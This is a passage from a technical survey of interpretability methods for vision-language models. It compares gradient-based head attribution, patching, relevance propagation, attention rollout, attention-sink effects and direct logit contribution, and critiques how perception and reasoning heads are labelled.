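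What the score means depends on the baseline. Suppose head 1 responds to the colour of the bus, so on the blue picture it subtracts 3 from the margin instead of adding 3. Patching in that output lowers the margin from 2 to −4 and raises the loss by 3.891. Attribution patching predicts a rise of only 0.715, because it applies the loss's shallow slope at $z = 2$ to the entire 6-point change in the margin.

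Suppose head 1 ignores the picture and favours "red" because the question mentions London. Its output is the same on both prompts, so patching changes nothing and its patching score is zero, but its gate score is still 0.358 and its removal score is still 1.186. The patching score is more informative about whether a head carried the colour from the image, provided the two pictures differ only in colour. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) note in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, that the second prompt largely defines the task being studied. If the second picture showed a dog instead of a bus, the score would no longer isolate the effect of colour.

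### Heads that gradients miss

Kramár and colleagues looked for components that attribution patching scores low even though patching them has a large effect. They found two common causes.

A gradient-based estimate can fail when the attention softmax saturates. If a head's score for one token exceeds its score for the only alternative by 10, the attention weight is 0.99995 and the gradient is close to zero. A query from the second prompt might reverse the gap and move the attention to the other token, but a straight-line estimate would miss this. The fix is to recompute the attention weights with the new query or key and use the gradient only for the steps after them. Doing this for every query and key takes less compute than two extra forward passes. It would not change a contribution map, because the map's gate multiplies the head's output, which comes after that head's own softmax. Only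 saturation in later layers can distort the map's score.

The other cause is cancellation between a head's direct effect on the answer, through the residual stream, and its indirect effect, through later layers. Suppose the direct effect is +1.0 and the indirect effect is −0.9, for a true total of 0.1. If the gradient overstates the indirect effect by 10%, at −0.99, the estimated total is 0.01, which is ten times too small.

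Kramár and colleagues' repair, GradDrop, repeats the backward pass once for each layer, blocking the gradient through that layer each time. It then combines the absolute values of the estimates:

$$\hat{c}(n) = \frac{1}{L-1}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\big|\hat{I}_{\ell}(n)\big| .$$

Here $\hat{I}_\ell$ is the estimate with layer $\ell$ blocked. If the indirect effect in the example runs through a single layer of a 36-layer model, GradDrop raises the head's score from 0.01 to about 0.04. That is still below the true 0.1, but the head is less likely to rank at the bottom.

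Attribution patching with both repairs is called AtP\*. In tests on Pythia, a family of text-only models with up to 12 billion parameters, it missed fewer important components than the plain version. Cancellation depended heavily on the pair of prompts, so GradDrop helped less when Kramár and colleagues averaged over many pairs. Single-answer contribution maps are not averaged this way, so they are more exposed to cancellation.

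The opposite error, a bright cell for a head that does little, is easier to catch. Kramár and colleagues recommend actually patching the top-ranked components, which takes one run each. Checking the 20 brightest heads of a contribution map by removal would take 20 runs. They also patch random subsets of the lower-ranked components to look for important ones, and calculate an upper limit on the effects they could have missed.

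### From the answer back to the image

Layer-wise relevance propagation starts with the answer's logit and works backwards, dividing each unit's score among the units that fed into it. For a linear layer, in which unit $j$ computes $z_j = \sum_i w_{ji}x_i$, the rule is

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{w_{ji}\,x_i}{z_j}\,R_j .$$

The scores in each layer add up to the same total. In the two-head example, dividing the margin of 2 between the heads gives head 1 a score of 3 and head 2 a score of −1. Because the method starts from logits, the scores don't shrink when the model is confident. The method also needs no second prompt.

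The standard rule doesn't fit the softmax or the products inside attention, so Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues (2024) derive new rules for them in *AttnLRP*. Their softmax rule loses some of the score to a constant term, because a softmax gives every token equal weight even when all its inputs are zero. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) accepts this loss in exchange for more faithful scores, and applies AttnLRP to language models' mistakes. It starts from the difference between two answers' logits, for example "red" minus "blue" for a hallucination.

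Relevance propagation can score heads as well as inputs. *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019) stops the backward calculation at the layer containing the heads it compares. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) describes a newer variant, relevance patching, which keeps the activation difference from attribution patching but replaces the gradient with a relevance signal. Implementations vary. According to *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025), early versions for transformers applied the propagation rules only inside attention blocks and skipped the MLPs.

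Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2021), in *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers*, designed a method for models that take both images and text. It multiplies each attention weight by its gradient with respect to the output, sets negative products to zero, and averages over heads. When image and text tokens share one sequence, as in Qwen3-VL, the update at each layer is

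$$\bar{A} = \mathbb{E}_h\big[(\nabla A \odot A)^{+}\big], \qquad R \leftarrow R + \bar{A}R .$$

$R$ starts as the identity matrix, so each token initially depends only on itself. After the last layer, the row for the position that produces the answer has one score for each text token and each image token. Because the method averages over heads, it gives no separate score for each head. It also sets negative products to zero, which removes evidence against the answer, and Achtibat and colleagues criticise it for this.

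Attention rollout, introduced in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (Abnar and Zuidema, 2020), is simpler still. It averages a layer's attention weights over its heads to get $W$, accounts for the residual connection with $A = 0.5W + 0.5I$, and multiplies the $A$ matrices across layers. For example, a word might place 80% of its attention on an earlier word that placed 60% of its own on the image one layer below. Rollout halves both weights and assigns the image $0.4 \times 0.3 = 0.12$ by this route, although the later word never attended to the image directly.

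On a small six-layer model that predicts whether a verb should be singular or plural, rollout's final-layer scores had a correlation of 0.71 with the effect of blanking out each word, compared with 0.29 for raw attention. On a sentiment model, rollout and raw attention both correlated poorly with input gradients (0.13 and 0.09, respectively).

Rollout has no term for the answer, so the answers "red" and "blue" get the same map. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) therefore treats it as a description of how attention spreads information, not of how the model's hidden states change. Abnar and Zuidema also warn that it favours early tokens in models that generate text from left to right, and these are the image tokens when a VLM prompt starts with a picture. When *AtMan* adapted rollout to a generative image-and-text model, most of the attention fell on the last two image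 patches. On OpenImages photographs, rollout's average precision was 43.6, against 65.5 for *AtMan*'s own method.

The table compares costs for a model like Qwen3-VL-8B, with 36 layers and 1,152 heads.

| Method | Baseline | Passes for one answer | What it scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contribution map | Silent head | 1 forward, 1 backward | Heads |
| Removal, one at a time | Silent head | 1,153 forward | Heads |
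| Integrated gradients, $m$ steps | All heads silent | $m$ forward, $m$ backward | Heads; also inputs, with a baseline input |
| Exact Shapley values | All heads silent | $2^{1152}$ forward | Heads; also inputs, with a baseline input |
| Attribution patching | Second prompt | 2 forward, 1 backward | Heads or other components |
| AtP\* | Second prompt | Under 4 forward, 37 backward | Heads or other components |
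| Relevance propagation | None | 1 forward, about 1 backward | Heads, tokens, image regions |
| Chefer and colleagues | None | 1 forward, 1 backward | Tokens, image regions |
| Attention rollout | None | 1 forward | Tokens, image regions |

### The methods ranked against each other

Mueller and colleagues built MIB, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, to compare methods on the same models and tasks. In its localisation track, they keep the parts of a model that a method ranks highest, replace all other activations with those from a second prompt, and measure how much of the model's preference for the right answer remains. They repeat this at ten sizes, keeping from 0.1% to 100% of the model's connections.

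The table shows two metrics, averaged over 11 combinations of model and task. The circuit-model distance (CMD) measures how far the reduced model's behaviour is from the full model's, so 0 is best. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) measures how well a method finds parts of the model that help with the task, so higher is better. The averages are calculated from the CMD scores of Mueller and colleagues and the CPR scores in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025). Arora and colleagues estimated the random CPR figure.

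| Method | CMD | CPR |
|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.72 | about 0.25 |
| Attribution patching, whole heads and MLPs | 0.39 | 0.59 |
| The same with integrated gradients | 0.32 | 0.89 |
| Attribution patching, single connections | 0.08 | 0.93 |
| The same with integrated gradients | 0.07 | 1.56 |

The second row is the closest to a contribution map, and its CPR was barely above random, between 0.26 and 0.30, in seven of the 11 combinations. Part of the gap between whole heads and single connections comes from the scoring, because including a head counts all its connections against the budget. This scoring effect doesn't explain the difference between the second and third rows, where integrated gradients improved CMD in ten of the 11 combinations.

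Exact patching of connections did not always score best either. On one task, its CMD was 0.02 for GPT-2 but 0.49 for Qwen-2.5. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they ran it on too few examples, and that the effect of patching one connection may not predict the effect of patching many together. Even a perfect estimate of the effect of removing a single head could therefore produce a poor ranking for a group of heads.

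Later entries have done much better at scoring connections. In the 2025 shared task that Arad and colleagues describe, one team averaged the scores from several methods and raised CPR for GPT-2 from 1.85 to 2.43. Another team discarded connections whose scores changed sign when it resampled the data. In September 2026, Arora and colleagues reported an average of 5.6 on the official leaderboard, compared with 1.95 for the runner-up. Their method, Matryoshka Attribution, learns a ranking by training. Each step picks a random number of parts to keep, then adjusts the scores so that the top-ranked parts preserve the answer. The first step amounts to a gradient score, so the gain comes from the later steps. The size of the lead should be interpreted with some caution, because CPR has no upper limit and depends mostly on large circuits.

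MIB's tasks all use text only. They cover working out who receives an object in a sentence, two-digit arithmetic, school science questions, and multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects. The colour questions include the answer in the prompt, for example by stating that a box is brown before asking what colour it is. The benchmark also ranks parts of a model over whole datasets, so it doesn't test maps of single answers.

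Kim and colleagues compared head rankings in ten VLMs that had to name the main object in a photograph. Their regression recovered the model's answer with fewer heads than random selection, attention weights or single-head removal did. They did not include a gradient score, so this comparison does not show how well contribution maps rank heads in a VLM.

The choice of formula can change which heads a study identifies, even in text-only models. In *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads*, Gema, Alex and Minervini (2026) ranked heads by how much their output directly raises the answer's logit. Only two of their top ten heads in Qwen3-8B, and three in Gemma-3-12B, were also in the top ten when ranked by activation patching.

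### Head maps and image heatmaps

An image heatmap from Chefer and colleagues' method or from relevance propagation could show that the answer "red" depended on the bus rather than on a red sign behind it. A contribution map can't show this because each cell sums a head's effects over all positions. The two heatmap methods also score text tokens, so they could show that the model copied "red" from its own reasoning rather than from the picture.

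An image heatmap doesn't show which layers or heads were involved. The bus might be bright whether the model correctly answers "blue" or incorrectly answers "red", since it has to use that region either way. If the answer is wrong, the heatmap wouldn't show whether an early layer encoded the colour incorrectly or a later one lost it. A contribution map could at least narrow down where to look.

Neither picture shows what information moved. The bus and the head could both be bright even if the model extracted only the vehicle's shape and guessed its colour. The grids also differ in resolution, and a heatmap over Qwen3-VL's image tokens has only about 192 cells at the image size Park and colleagues used. Tracing scores back to individual pixels means going through the vision encoder. Achtibat and colleagues found that gradient noise was much worse in vision transformers than in language models,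 and they needed an extra rule to suppress it.

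## How heads come to be called perception heads and reasoning heads

A contribution map shows how sensitive the answer was to each head, but not whether a head is a "perception" or "reasoning" head. Lu and colleagues get those labels from a separate calculation that uses only a head's layer and the share of its attention that falls on the image, not the loss, the target word or the gradient. The labelled heads therefore need not be the ones with bright cells on the map. Lu and colleagues expect some mismatch, since their premise is that heads capable of supporting perception and reasoning already exist in these models but do not dominate the output. They amplify the labelled heads to change that.

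### The rule and its thresholds

The visual attention ratio of head $h$ in layer $l$ is the total attention weight that it places on image tokens from some position $i^{*}$:

$$\rho^{(l,h)} = \sum_{j\,\in\,\text{image}} a^{(l,h)}_{i^{*}j}.$$

Every other token counts as text, so a ratio of 0.3 means 30% of the attention on the image and 70% on text. (Lu and colleagues write this ratio as $S_v$, but it has nothing to do with the signed sensitivity $S$.)

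A head is a perception head if its layer is at or before one boundary and its ratio is above a threshold. It is a reasoning head if its layer is at or after another boundary and its ratio is below a second, much lower threshold. All other heads stay unlabelled. Lu and colleagues use these settings for their three models:

| Model | Perception head | Reasoning head |
|---|---|---|
| Ocean-R1 | Layer 7 or earlier, ratio at least 0.22 | Layer 3 or later, ratio at most 0.01 |
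| R1-Onevision | Layer 7 or earlier, ratio at least 0.30 | Layer 3 or later, ratio at most 0.01 |
| Kimi-VL | Layer 10 or earlier, ratio at least 0.27 | Layer 5 or later, ratio at most 0.01 |

A layer-5 head with a ratio of 0.25 is a perception head in Ocean-R1 but has no label in R1-Onevision, although both models are fine-tuned from Qwen2.5-VL. A layer-20 head that puts 60% of its attention on the image has no label in any of the three models.

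The two bands overlap in layers 3 to 7 of Ocean-R1 and layers 5 to 10 of Kimi-VL, so these layers can contain both kinds of head. This conflicts with the paper's definition, which requires the perception boundary to be no deeper than the reasoning boundary. It also makes "deep reasoning heads" a loose description, since Ocean-R1's reasoning heads can be in any of its 28 layers except the first few.

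Under this rule, a head counts as a reasoning head if at least 99% of its attention goes to text tokens. Such a head might combine two premises, but it might also copy the previous word or keep track of commas, and the rule doesn't distinguish these cases. "Text-attending head" would be a more literal name.

Even a head with no preference for the image can pass the perception threshold. If such a head spreads its attention evenly over 192 image tokens and 20 text tokens, its ratio is 0.91, far above Ocean-R1's threshold of 0.22, so it is labeled a perception head if its layer is early enough. The ratio falls as the model writes out its reasoning. Once there are more than 680 text tokens, the ratio is below 0.22 and the head loses its label, even though it still spreads its attention evenly.

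### One position or an average

The formula uses attention from a single position $i^{*}$, but Lu and colleagues describe the ratio as an average over all positions, and their notation table also calls it an average. The two versions can give opposite labels. Suppose a prompt has 200 image tokens followed by 200 text tokens, and a layer-5 head attends only to the image from image positions and only to text from text positions. Its average ratio is 0.5, which makes it a perception head in Ocean-R1, but its ratio from the last position is 0, which makes it a reasoning head.

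Averaging also makes the perception label more likely in general, because image tokens near the start of a prompt have little to attend to except one another.

The way models generate text may reconcile the two descriptions. A model usually processes the whole prompt in one pass, then each new token in its own pass. An average over the positions in the current pass would cover the whole prompt at first and a single position at every later step. A head's label could then change partway through an answer. Lu and colleagues do mention that the number of selected heads varies from token to token.

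### Perceiving first and reasoning later

The depth boundaries reflect the view that early layers extract evidence from the image and later layers reason over text. Lu and colleagues argue for this view partly by analogy with the architecture, in which the vision encoder handles perception and the language model handles reasoning. The analogy is weak because the encoder finishes before the language model's first layer begins. A division between the two components gives no reason to expect another among the language model's own layers.

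The observational evidence is better. In *Unveiling Visual Perception in Language Models*, Bi, Guo and colleagues (2024) measured attention in nine LLaVA-type models with 3.8 to 13 billion parameters. They used PointQA, a set of counting questions about a marked region of a picture, such as how many people are in it. Each answer is a single digit from 1 to 7, so they could measure how the answer token's attention was distributed without interference from earlier output. They averaged the results over 5,700 examples.

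Attention to the image was high in the first layers, fell towards the middle, rose again, and then tapered off, though a few heads attended strongly to the image again at the end. Lu and colleagues cite this study for a simpler pattern, in which the visual ratio stays high through the middle layers and then declines. Their summary omits the early dip and the late return. The late return matters because their rule cannot label a final-layer head as a perception head, however much it attends to the image.

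Naming the object in the question also caused additional heads to attend to the image, while drawing a box around the relevant region made little difference. A fixed cut-off by depth would miss one of these additional heads, which Bi and colleagues identify as (30,12), apparently head 12 in layer 30 of a 32-layer model.

The pattern did not hold on every dataset either. On POPE, which asks whether an object is present, and MMBench, a general test of VLMs, distinctive attention patterns appeared mainly in the first few layers. Bi and colleagues then used the logit lens, which converts a model's intermediate vectors into word predictions. For POPE and MMBench, the predictions settled after the early layers, while for PointQA they kept changing through the middle ones. Bi and colleagues suggest that PointQA requires the model to use the image twice, once to find the object and once to count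 similar ones. If so, the layer at which a model stops using the image would depend on the question.

Models of the same family mostly shared the same visual heads, with correlations above 0.8, but correlations between families were below 0.1. Boundaries found for one model are therefore unlikely to suit a model from another family.

Bi and colleagues went on to build a score for ranking visual heads, and one feature of it calls for caution. The score multiplies a head's image attention by a factor that depends on how narrowly the head focuses and on its layer:

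$$\text{score} = (\text{image attention}) \times \big(1 + C \cdot f(l)\big), \qquad f(l) = \frac{k}{l+\epsilon} + a e^{-bl}.$$

$C$ is a measure of concentration between 0 and 1, and $f(l)$ shrinks as the layer number $l$ grows. Bi and colleagues use $f(l)$ to raise the scores of heads in early layers, where attention is less concentrated. If two heads have the same image attention and the same concentration, the earlier one scores higher. A ranking by this score is therefore poor evidence that visual heads are mostly early. The layer-by-layer pattern above doesn't have this problem, because it comes from raw attention weights.

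### Moving the boundaries

Lu and colleagues chose the layer boundaries by testing more than 150 combinations on Ocean-R1, with the thresholds and amplification strength fixed, and measuring accuracy on three benchmarks. The best combination beat the worst by 27.4%, which they take as evidence for clear functional boundaries.

The best boundaries depended on the task. On SEED-Bench, which mostly tests visual understanding, accuracy peaked with the perception boundary at layers 5 to 9 and the reasoning boundary at layers 2 to 5. On MathVision, a set of competition mathematics problems with pictures, accuracy peaked with the reasoning boundary near layer 10, and the two high-scoring regions did not overlap. A reasoning boundary near layer 24 also worked well. Accuracy was low from roughly layer 10 to layer 17, and Lu and colleagues suggest that perception and reasoning are intertwined there.

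The sweep cannot really support that interpretation, because moving the reasoning boundary adds or removes a whole set of amplified heads. With the boundary at layer 3, the method amplifies text-attending heads in every layer from 3 onwards, including layers 10 to 17. Moving the boundary to layer 12 and then 24 leaves successively smaller subsets of those heads. If amplifying heads in layers 10 to 17 were harmful, it would also harm performance at the setting that Lu and colleagues chose. A cleaner test would amplify heads in one narrow band of layers at a time and keep the number of heads constant.

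The thresholds came from similar tuning. Performance declined gradually as a looser reasoning threshold raised the share of heads labeled as reasoning heads from about 6% to about 18%. So benchmark accuracy, rather than any visible break in the attention patterns, determined where "perception" ends and "reasoning" begins. A boundary chosen this way is weak evidence of a natural division in the model.

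Lu and colleagues concede much of this in their discussion of limitations. They write that good boundaries form bands instead of a crisp threshold, that the best values vary by task, and that the model seems to go through "a gradual transition from perception to reasoning". They also accept that individual layers may play mixed roles, although the names "perception head" and "reasoning head" imply a sharper division.

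### The 2019 dispute over attention

Well before VLMs became common, researchers were arguing about what attention weights explain. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, studied text models in which a recurrent network reads the words and a single attention layer then weighs them. They reasoned that if attention explained a prediction, the attention weights should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and very different weights should lead to a different prediction.

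Jain and Wallace found that attention weights did not consistently match gradient-based importance, and that changing the weights did not consistently change the prediction. For film reviews, the rank correlation between attention and gradient-based importance averaged 0.37, where 1 is perfect agreement. For sorting newsgroup posts into hockey and baseball, it was about 0.1. In one negative review, the model attended mainly to the word "waste", but other weights that highlighted "was" instead left the prediction at 0.01, which is firmly negative. One exception was a model that detected diabetes in hospital notes. Moving its attention away from the few telling words did change its output.

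They suspected that the recurrent network was responsible. Before attention is applied, the network can mix information from all the other words into the vector at each word, so a weight on "waste" isn't purely a weight on that word. In much simpler models without this mixing, the attention weights agreed better with the gradients, with a correlation of about 0.65 on the film reviews.

In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) accepted the correlation results but objected to the swapped weights. Jain and Wallace had detached the attention weights from the network that produced them and searched for new ones separately for each example. With so much freedom, finding alternatives was unsurprising and did not show that any trained model would attend that way. Wiegreffe and Pinter also thought attention could provide *an* explanation without being the only one.

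They proposed four tests:

- They replaced the learned attention with equal weights. On news articles, the F1 score, a measure of accuracy, barely fell, from 0.964 to 0.960, so attention on that task could hardly explain anything.
- They retrained the model from eight random starting points to see how much attention varies anyway. For some predictions it varied a lot, which made the alternatives found by Jain and Wallace less striking.
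- They gave the attention weights to a simpler model that processed each word in isolation. On the diabetes task, it scored 0.753 with the trained weights and 0.404 with equal ones.
- They trained complete models to imitate the original's predictions while attending differently. These models succeeded to a degree, but on three of four tasks their attention weights were much less useful to the simpler model.

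The last result supports both sides, because trained attention captures something about which words matter, yet a model can reach almost the same predictions with quite different attention. Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that this should make anyone looking for a single faithful explanation in attention weights cautious. Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, reached a similar middle position by changing the attention weights in trained text classifiers. They found that attention "noisily predicts" importance and that rankings based on gradients often predicted the effects of these changes better. According to *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024), some later work has argued that whether attention explains a model's predictions depends heavily on the language task.

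None of these experiments involved images or labels for individual heads, and their models had one attention layer, whereas a VLM has dozens. But Jain and Wallace's suggested explanation also applies to transformers, because text positions can hold information that earlier heads copied from the image. A head that attends only to such positions has a visual ratio near zero and can count as a reasoning head, even if it only passes on visual information such as the colour of a bus. Attention weights also did poorly in Kim and colleagues' comparison of head rankings, which is another reason for caution.

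### How much attention and how focused

The visual attention ratio adds up a head's attention to the image regardless of where in the image it falls. A head that concentrates on the bus and a head that covers the whole street can both have a ratio of 0.4. This omission is odd because Lu and colleagues define perceptual bias, the error that perception heads are supposed to correct, as overly diffuse attention.

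*Deeper Thought, Weaker Aim* (Peng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured the amount and the focus of a head's image attention separately. Its image attention ratio, $R_{\text{img}}$, divides the head's average attention per image token by its average per token overall. Attention spread evenly over all tokens always gives 1, so text length doesn't distort the ratio the way it distorts Lu and colleagues' rule. The paper measured focus by the entropy of the head's image attention, which is zero if all of that attention falls on one token and highest if it is spread evenly across the image.

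They computed both measures for the heads of five models, from 2 to 7 billion parameters, on 1,500 examples from TextVQA, whose questions require reading text in photographs. The two measures rose together almost in a straight line, with average correlations from 0.923 to 0.991, so heads that attended more to the image tended to spread their attention more widely over it. Heads at the top of this line seem to have little preference between image and text. For a head that spreads its attention evenly over the 576 image tokens in LLaVA-1.5-7B, the fitted line predicts an $R_{\text{img}}$ of about 1.06, close to the score of 1 for a head with no preference.

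TextVQA also has boxes that mark the part of each picture needed for the answer. The heads that attended most to the areas inside these boxes were exceptions to the trend, combining high image attention with low entropy. Peng and colleagues conclude that high attention to the image is not enough to identify a head that processes visual information. They keep the half of the heads with the highest $R_{\text{img}}$ and then pick those with the lowest entropy relative to $R_{\text{img}}$.

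A separate analysis of seven models and 1,450 examples averaged attention over the heads in each layer. Attention to the relevant region was higher when the model answered correctly, and lower when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning than when it asked for a direct answer. The link with correctness is a correlation, and an easy question could produce both focused attention and a correct answer. The analysis measured attention from the last token of the question, before the model had written any reasoning. The result therefore shows that the prompt affects where the model attends at the start, but not that its attention drifts as the reasoning gets longer.

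Deng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Mind What Matters for Reasoning*, also require more than a high total. To choose which heads to train to attend to the right part of the picture, they look for heads that respond strongly to the image and already favour the relevant region, which a segmentation model outlines. Depending on the VLM, 3% to 15% of heads qualify. The rule has no depth condition, so a late head can qualify as easily as an early one.

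Their measure of response is also flawed, because it averages the raw attention scores before the softmax. Adding 5 to all of a head's scores raises this measure by 5 but doesn't change the attention weights. A head can therefore have a high measured response to the image even when its scores for text are higher still and text gets nearly all the attention. The second condition doesn't correct for this, since it compares the relevant region only with the rest of the image.

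### Attention sinks

Some image tokens attract heavy attention whatever the question. Kang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *See What You Are Told*, noticed that the same few patches had high weights in LLaVA-1.5-7B's attention maps whether the word was "knife" or "cup". They call these tokens visual attention sinks, after a similar effect in language models, where the start-of-text marker and punctuation marks often draw large attention weights despite having little meaning.

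Sink tokens can be recognised by a few fixed entries in their vectors that are very large. In LLaVA-1.5-7B these are entries 1415 and 2533, which are also very large in the start-of-text marker. Kang and colleagues count a token as a sink if one of these entries is at least 20 times the typical size (the root mean square) of the entries in its vector. In this model, visual sinks appear in layer 2 and persist to the last layer, so they affect most of the layers that Lu and colleagues search for perception heads.

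To check whether sinks matter, Kang and colleagues stopped text tokens from attending to them. Performance hardly changed, but it dropped significantly when they blocked the same number of random image tokens. They also found sinks mostly in the background of the picture. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because on one set of photographs the background contained 90.5% of sinks but also 82.9% of all image tokens.

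A token can receive a lot of attention and still contribute little because the head multiplies each attention weight by the vector it copies from the token. Suppose a head puts 0.25 of its attention on a sink and 0.05 on the bus. If the vector from the sink has length 0.1 and the one from the bus has length 2, the sink contributes 0.025 and the bus contributes 0.1, four times as much. Kang and colleagues measured contributions this way and found that sinks contributed much less than other image tokens.

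The head in this example has a visual attention ratio of 0.30, enough to make it a perception head in Ocean-R1 if it is in layer 7 or earlier. Most of that ratio comes from a token that barely affects the head's output. To guard against this, Kang and colleagues first discard heads with less than 0.2 of their attention on the image. They then keep only those for which most of the image attention falls on tokens other than sinks, with a cut-off between 50% and 90% depending on the task. Lu and colleagues' rule has a similar first step, with thresholds of 0.22 to 0.30, but no second step.

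The second step can go wrong too. Only 17% of the example head's image attention falls outside the sink, so Kang and colleagues would reject the head, even though most of what it takes from the image comes from the bus. Peng and colleagues raise a related objection, that sink-like patterns can occur on regions relevant to the question. Entropy doesn't solve the problem, because a head that attends only to a single sink looks perfectly focused. Peng and colleagues deal with this later, when they locate the relevant region, by subtracting the average attention map of heads that seem to respond only to the background.

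Sinks among the text tokens cause the opposite problem. A head that puts 99% of its attention on the start-of-text marker has a visual ratio of 0.01 or less, and from layer 3 onwards it counts as a reasoning head under Ocean-R1's settings. If the vector it copies from the marker is tiny, the head is close to idle. Its cell in a contribution map would then probably be dark, so checking the labelled heads against the map would be an easy way to find such cases.

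## What a head writes, compared with where it looks

Attention sinks are an extreme case of a more general problem. The visual attention ratio uses only a head's attention weights and ignores the vectors it copies. Let $a_j$ be the head's attention weight on token $j$, $v_j$ that token's value vector, and $W_O$ the head's own block of the output projection. At the current position, the head adds

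$$\sum_j a_j\,v_jW_O .$$

Doubling $v_j$ doubles token $j$'s term in this sum, just as doubling $a_j$ would, but an attention map shows only the second change.

### The length of the copied vector

In *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020) proposed norm-based analysis, which measures the length of each term, $\lVert a_j v_j W_O\rVert$, instead of the weight alone. Kang and colleagues made the same kind of measurement for visual sinks.

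Kobayashi and colleagues tried it on BERT with 992 passages from Wikipedia. Earlier work had found that BERT's heads give very large weights to the separator token that marks the end of a passage. They confirmed this, but found that the separator contributed little, because heads that attended to it more tended to copy a shorter vector from it. The rank correlation between weight and vector length was −0.69 for separators and −0.06 for ordinary tokens. This supports an older suggestion that a head attends to the separator when it has nothing useful to collect. Common words also had shorter vectors than rare ones, although their attention weights were no different on average.

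Norm-based analysis measures a vector's length but not its direction. Two vectors of equal length can have opposite effects on the model's score for the word "red", or one of them may have no effect. The analysis can therefore show that a head took a lot from the bus in a picture, but not that this made any particular answer more likely.

### Direct logit contribution

To bring in the answer, we can use the output layer, which has one column $u_y$ for each word $y$ in the vocabulary. In the notation above, Gema and colleagues score what a head takes from token $j$ as

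$$\phi_j = a_j\,(v_jW_O)\cdot u_y .$$

The sum of $\phi_j$ over all tokens is the head's direct logit contribution to $y$, which is how much its output raises the logit of $y$ when passed straight through the output layer. This contribution can differ from what attention weights suggest. In one example, two heads both attend to "Eiffel Tower" when the right answer is "Yuki", the name of someone connected with it. Head A has an attention weight of 0.30, but its contribution is about zero because its output is at right angles to the direction for "Yuki". Head B has a weight of only 0.08 but contributes 1.3.

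The score ignores everything that happens between the head and the output layer. Later heads can pass on what a head wrote, amplified or reversed, and an MLP can turn a vector unrelated to "red" into one that supports it. Leaving out the final normalisation can also change the ranking of heads, because in Gema and colleagues' models it multiplies each entry of the vector by its own learned weight. They treat this step as a nearly uniform rescaling, which would leave the ranking intact.

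*An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution* (2023) shows that the score can be badly misleading in a four-layer model that completes "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the" with "bottom". Replacing a first-layer head's input with unrelated text did not change the measured preference for "bottom" over "top", even though the head no longer had any information about the cupboard. Later parts of the model erase much of what this head writes, so the score includes an effect that never reaches the answer.

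Large models have a similar problem. *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023) studied how the language model Chinchilla answers multiple-choice questions. It patched each of the 45 components with the largest direct effects on the answers to measure that component's total effect. Total effects followed direct effects "only somewhat", and the two components with the largest direct effects had much smaller total effects.

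The direct score is least reliable for early layers, because more computation follows them. Gema and colleagues checked this on one model, Gemma-3-27B, using a tuned lens, which applies a linear correction to each layer, fitted to the model's final predictions. Most high-scoring heads were still in the later layers, but the tuned lens also found two heads in layer 11 that the direct score had missed. Because the correction is linear, it cannot recover an effect that depends on an MLP.

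### How it relates to the loss gradient

The gradient used in a contribution map includes every path from the head to the answer, even those through later heads and MLPs, and sums over all token positions. Direct logit contribution includes only one path, from one position.

Gema and colleagues connect the two by supposing that the direct path is the only one. If $p_v$ is the probability of word $v$ and $\phi_v$ is the head's direct contribution to it, the earlier formula for signed sensitivity becomes, for a target word $y$,

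$$S = -(1-p_y)\,\phi_y + \sum_{v\neq y} p_v\,\phi_v .$$

They call the first term dominant and conclude that removing a head should raise the loss in proportion to $\phi_y$. That doesn't follow in general, because the probabilities in the second term add up to $1-p_y$, so the other words together have as much total weight as the target. If "red" and "blue" are the only candidates and a head raises both logits by 3, its direct contribution to "red" is 3, but its effect on the loss is zero.

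Scoring the difference between two words avoids this, as does subtracting the head's average effect on all the words, an option in *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*. Direct logit contribution does have one advantage over the gradient, which is that it has no factor of $1-p_y$ and so does not shrink towards zero when the model is confident.

### Finding the heads that supply an answer

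Gema and colleagues' method, Logit-Contribution Scoring, uses this quantity to rank heads. They hid a fact in 1,000 to 5,000 tokens of other text and asked questions whose wording didn't match it, so the model couldn't just find and copy a matching phrase. They scored each head by its direct contribution from the fact's tokens minus its contribution from an average stretch of other text of the same length. In their worked example, the fact's 12 tokens contribute 4.7 to "Yuki", and 12 average tokens from elsewhere contribute 0.23.

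They then disabled the top-ranked heads by replacing their queries with an average, which made their attention roughly uniform. In Qwen3-8B, disabling 50 heads this way lowered the overlap between the model's answers and the correct ones from 0.401 to zero. The overlap fell only to 0.292 when they chose the heads by an older method, which credits a head for attending to the same token that the model writes next. Disabling random heads never lowered it below 0.358. Recall of well-known facts and simple arithmetic stayed near normal, so the top-ranked heads were not ones the model needs for every task.

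The comparison with the older method overstates the benefit of looking at what heads write, because the two methods also differ in other ways. Gema and colleagues therefore tested their own score with only one change, replacing $\phi_j$ with the attention weight $a_j$. Direct contribution found heads whose removal did more damage in three of the six models and did about equally well in two. Attention did better in Gemma-3-27B, where disabling 20 heads left a score of 0.118 when heads were ranked by attention and 0.369 when they were ranked by contribution.

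They also considered the objection that disabling heads that push towards the right word is bound to hurt performance. As a check, they disabled the heads with the most negative scores, which they describe as pushing towards the right answer from the surrounding text, and performance barely changed. But a head also gets a negative score if it reads the fact and pushes against the right answer, and removing such a head would not be expected to hurt performance. The check is weaker than it looks unless we know how many of the disabled heads were of this second type.

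All these experiments used text only. Two of the six models, both Gemma-3, can take images, but Gema and colleagues leave image inputs for future work.

### Pointer heads and writer heads

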